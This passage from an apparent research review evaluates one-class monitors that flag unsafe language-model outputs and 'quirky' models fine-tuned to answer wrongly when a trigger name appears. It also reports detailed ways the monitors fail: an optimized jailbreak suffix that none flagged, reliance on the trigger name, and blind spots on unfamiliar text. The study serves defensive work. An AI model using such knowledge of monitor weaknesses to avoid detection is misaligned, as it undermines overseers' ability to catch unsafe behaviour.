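1. Run the language model on about 206,000 safe examples, and store the feature of the last token of its response at one layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. Train the autoencoder on these features and convert each one to its list of units.
3. Divide the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means.
4. Keep only the units that are active most often across the safe data, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection is the mask $M$.
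5. For a new response, find the nearest cluster centre $\mu_c$ and compute

$$s(z)=\sum_{j\in M}|z_j-\mu_{c,j}|.$$

The clusters let the monitor compare a maths answer with other maths answers instead of with an average of maths, code and conversation. Chen and colleagues argue that nearby examples use mostly the same few units, so each comparison involves far fewer dimensions than the full list.

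Their second method learns a separate mask for each cluster, choosing a small set of units that can still reconstruct the cluster's features. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. Its alarm score is the reconstruction error, which should be large for a response unlike the cluster's safe examples.

### Results on six models

The unsafe test cases came from three categories: requests for harmful content (BeaverTails), toxic and hateful language (ToxiGen), and jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods (HarmBench). The table gives the average AUROC over the three. The last column shows results for a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples.

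| Model | Single Gaussian | Mixture of Gaussians | Shared mask | Learned masks | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

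On every model, at least one sparse method beat the single Gaussian, but usually only slightly. Much of the average gain comes from GPT-oss. Across the other four models with at least 8 billion parameters, the single Gaussian and both sparse methods each average between 0.905 and 0.907.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the differences are larger. On average across the six models, the single Gaussian and the shared mask each caught 44% of unsafe cases, the learned masks caught 57%, and the linear probe caught 93%.

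Chen and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the original features, with no autoencoder, averaged 0.903 on the five larger models, about the same as the shared mask's 0.904. When they gave each cluster its own mask of most frequently active units, which follows the idea of local structure more closely, the average fell to 0.790.

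Another concern is that Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the size of the mask by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral, the shared mask had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. A builder without unsafe examples would have no obvious way to choose 50 over the others. The published figures therefore probably overstate how well the method would work in the situation it is designed for.

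### What the gap to the linear probe means

The linear probe's results show that the features do distinguish these safe and unsafe cases, although the one-class methods failed to find the distinction. The clearest example is Qwen2 1.5B, the smallest model. Chen and colleagues attribute its low one-class scores to the quality of its features, but the probe reached 0.982 on that model, higher than on Llama 3.

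Variation in many irrelevant directions can hide such a distinction, as it did for the cable in the example with 640 features. If unsafe cases differ from safe ones by three standard deviations in one of 1,000 directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.56, while a probe that has used labels to learn the right direction reaches 0.98.

Labels also helped in a follow-up experiment, which used them to correct the shared-mask scores. On every model, between two and nine clusters contained half of the unsafe cases, and one Llama 3 cluster held 60,372 unsafe cases and only 510 safe ones. The cluster a response falls into is therefore a strong indicator of whether it is unsafe, but the score measures only the distance to the cluster's centre. Nothing in the safe data indicates which clusters are likely to contain unsafe cases.

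Chen and colleagues replaced the score $s$ in cluster $c$ with $a_cs+b_c$ and fitted $a_c$ and $b_c$ using 1% of the unsafe cases (about 3,100) along with safe ones. This raises the scores of all responses in a suspicious cluster. On a harder test that included new kinds of harmless text, the corrected monitor's AUROC was between 0.962 and 0.986. However, this monitor is no longer one-class, and it was fitted on examples of every category in the test.

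The same applies to the linear probe, so the gap in the main table probably makes labels look more useful against new kinds of misbehavior than they are. A probe trained on hateful language and known jailbreaks might well miss a lie about a tool call, as the guard models in Feng and colleagues' experiment often did.

### New harmless text and a new attack

In the main test, the safe cases came from the same sources as the training data, which included the harmless parts of the three unsafe benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text the monitor had not seen: everyday scenarios with a choice of endings, and ordinary requests for help. Without the label-based correction, the shared mask's AUROC on this test ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, where a random unsafe case usually looked more ordinary than a random safe one.

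At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, the monitor flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text. For Gemma, it flagged 62%. If such text made up a tenth of a Gemma service's harmless traffic, it would cause more than half of the false alarms. Operators could add it to the trusted data once they noticed the problem, but they would have to keep doing so as people found new uses for the service.

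The monitor also failed against a jailbreak that searches for text to add to a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B, and the monitor flagged none of them. The attack was optimized only to avoid refusals and did not use the monitor's score, so it was just an unfamiliar jailbreak, which one-class monitoring is supposed to catch. Chen and colleagues instead present the failure as a general weakness of fixed defences, which an attacker can learn to evade.

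### Models trained to give wrong answers

Most of these tests concern harmful content. A more direct test of behavior uses models known to answer wrongly in certain situations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such models by fine-tuning eight language models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". One faulty rule was to count a city as being in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

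To build their monitor, they trained a probe at each layer of the network to predict the correct answers to Alice's easy questions. They collected the probes' outputs for each question into a short list and fitted a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions. They then used the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They trained the monitor with correct answers to the easy questions but no examples of Bob.

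The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks but weaker on three (state and provincial capitals, science questions and book authorship), because the models' behavior differed less between Alice and Bob on those tasks. The good results may partly reflect disagreement between layers. When the model gave Bob's wrong answer, probes on the middle layers often still indicated the correct one, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

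However, every trusted prompt in the test contained the name "Alice", so a monitor could do well just by responding to its absence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for each role. The trusted data used four of the names for Alice's role with easy questions, and the test used 12 other names for each role with hard questions. Detection became harder on nearly every task, which suggests that earlier monitors had relied on the name.

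Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to the features. The table gives its AUROC on six tasks, averaged over layers.

| Question | Faulty rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | accept it if the first digit is one too high | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Does this city have over 30,000 people? | check whether its country is among the ten most populous | 0.867 | 0.504 |
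| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | check whether it is east of Greenwich | 0.812 | rule not learned |
| Is this review positive? | look for words on a list of positive words | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | look for words such as "not" or "never" | 0.549 | rule not learned |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | check whether a supporting text contains it | 0.464 | rule not learned |

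The monitors did well on arithmetic, but their results on other tasks were uneven. Over all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, did slightly better (0.846 and 0.762). On Llama, counting the sparse-autoencoder units that were never active on trusted data gave 0.737. Across tasks and layers, these scores correlated with those of the Mahalanobis distance (0.97 for the local outlier factor and 0.99 for the unit count), so the detectable tasks were largely the same whichever formula was used.

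The Llama average, taken over ten tasks with the layers combined, is misleadingly low. On three of the tasks, the model didn't learn to behave differently for Bob, so there was no misbehavior to find. Without these three, the average is about 0.86. The monitor still failed seriously on city populations and reviews, where Llama did follow the faulty rules but the AUROC was close to 0.5.

Even the successes don't show that the monitors detect wrong answers. The faulty rules sometimes give the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those questions separately. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better when Alice and Bob agreed than when they disagreed (0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral, and 0.750 against 0.712 on Llama). It apparently responds to the context or to how the model reaches its answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. That could still help find a model that is right for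 the wrong reasons, but it will also flag correct answers.

### Choosing which deviations matter

A monitor trained only on good behavior doesn't have to treat all deviations alike. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared monitors for a robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. One monitor, logpZO, measures how unusual the model's features are compared with those from successful runs. Their own monitor is a linear probe that uses the features to predict how much of the task remains. If a successful run takes $T$ steps, the correct value at step $t$ is $1-t/T$, so the training labels come directly from the clock. The alarm score is

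$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big),$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the predicted remainder and $\mu_T$ is the average length of successful runs. A high score means that the robot is behind schedule.

The table gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful runs in simulation. For the last column, the monitors were trained on three tasks and tested on three others, in all 20 possible combinations.

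| Monitor | Training runs | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | successes only | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Progress probe | successes only | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Best failure classifier | successes and failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |

A new task is unusual even when the robot does it correctly, which would explain the drop for logpZO. The progress probe detects when the robot falls behind schedule, which indicates trouble on any task. But it detects only that kind of failure, so it might miss a robot that does something dangerous on schedule.

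The results on a real robot arm are less clear. LogpZO's AUROC for distinguishing failed from successful moments, computed per task and averaged over the six tasks, fell from 0.76 on familiar tasks to 0.69 on new ones, while the progress probe's rose from 0.72 to 0.81. Nearly all of the probe's increase came from pouring coffee beans, where its AUROC rose from 0.26 to 0.84. With only 20 runs per task, that increase may be mostly noise.

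### Collapse, high dimension or irrelevant directions?

When a one-class monitor fails, there are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible reason | Experiment | Result if the reason is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse has erased the difference | train a labelled probe on this layer and on earlier ones | the probe works only on earlier layers |
| There are too few examples for the number of dimensions | refit the monitor with more trusted examples | detection improves |
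| Irrelevant directions hide the difference | score only some of the directions | detection improves |
| Trusted data lack some harmless variation | add harmless cases from new sources | false alarms fall |

Collapse doesn't explain the gap in the six-model study, because a linear probe on the autoencoder's units separated safe from unsafe cases almost perfectly. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues also listed the units active in most safe cases and the units active in most unsafe cases. In the median cluster, at least 94% of the units on either list were on both, so safe and unsafe cases differed mainly in how strongly the units were active. This comparison covered only the units in the mask, which are common in safe data, so it could have missed units that respond only to unsafe text.

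For the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the normal and faulty cases were:

$$S=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together. No monitor did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are equally large, the trace ratio is $t=1-S/4$. At $S=0.1$ it is 0.975, so a monitor can work when only 2.5% of the variance separates the two groups. The features are nowhere near collapsed into a "normal" point and a "faulty" point. A small $S$ could mean that the network hardly represents the difference, or that other variation is much larger.

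A shortage of examples also probably doesn't explain the single Gaussian's results in the six-model study. The Gaussian was fit to about 165,000 examples with at most 4,096 dimensions, which is plenty for estimating a covariance matrix. The quirky-model datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions, so poor estimates may well have contributed to the results there. Refitting the same monitor with more trusted questions would test this, as a similar comparison did for requests to a voice assistant.

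The evidence that irrelevant directions weaken the score is stronger. Removing the mask, so that the score included every unit, lowered the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma. On the other four models it changed the AUROC by at most 0.014. Chen and colleagues also construct an example in which one unit separates safe from unsafe cases perfectly, while many weak units switch on and off at random. With 16,384 random units, the score would have an AUROC of about 0.65 without a mask and 1 with one. The example shows that irrelevant units can lower the AUROC in this way, but the mask works there only because the informative unit is also the most often active in safe data.

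Johnston and colleagues found separate evidence in quirky models, using a score that also draws on unlabelled test data. The score rescales the features so that trusted data vary equally in all directions, finds the direction in which the test data vary most, and gives that direction extra weight. This raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. For Llama's judgments of reviews, it rose from 0.541 to 0.789 with the layers combined. The features therefore contained a usable signal that the ordinary distance had missed. *Hodoscope* (2026) makes a similar comparison, looking for actions that are more common in one group of AI agents than in others.

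This approach needs misbehavior to be common in the test data, as it was in the quirky-model experiment. Rare misbehavior would add too little variance to stand out, for the same reason that k-means would probably miss a small group of cable frames.

Sometimes a different measurement works better than a new weighting of the same features. On Mistral's sentence-implication task, the Mahalanobis distance on the features had an AUROC of 0.549. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much the answer would change if each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, produced its average output instead. The local outlier factor applied to these estimates had an AUROC of 0.825. The faulty rule evidently changed how the network arrived at its answer, even though the distance score barely detected the change in the features at a typical layer.

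Gaps in the trusted data explain other failures. New harmless text alone ruined the shared-mask scores, although the language models and their features stayed the same. A similar problem affected two of the quirky tasks. The correct answer was "yes" to every easy question about city populations and to none of the hard ones, and the shift was almost as extreme for the science questions. A monitor fitted on easy questions would therefore score even a correct answer to a hard question as unusual. Balancing the answers in the trusted data would show how much of the failure this shift explains.

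None of these experiments compares a labelled probe with a one-class monitor on a kind of misbehavior that is new to both. The three unsafe categories in the six-model study would allow such a test. Researchers could train the probe on two categories, choose all settings without the third, and then test both monitors on it. The test would also need harmless text from new sources, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything unfamiliar would look better than it is.
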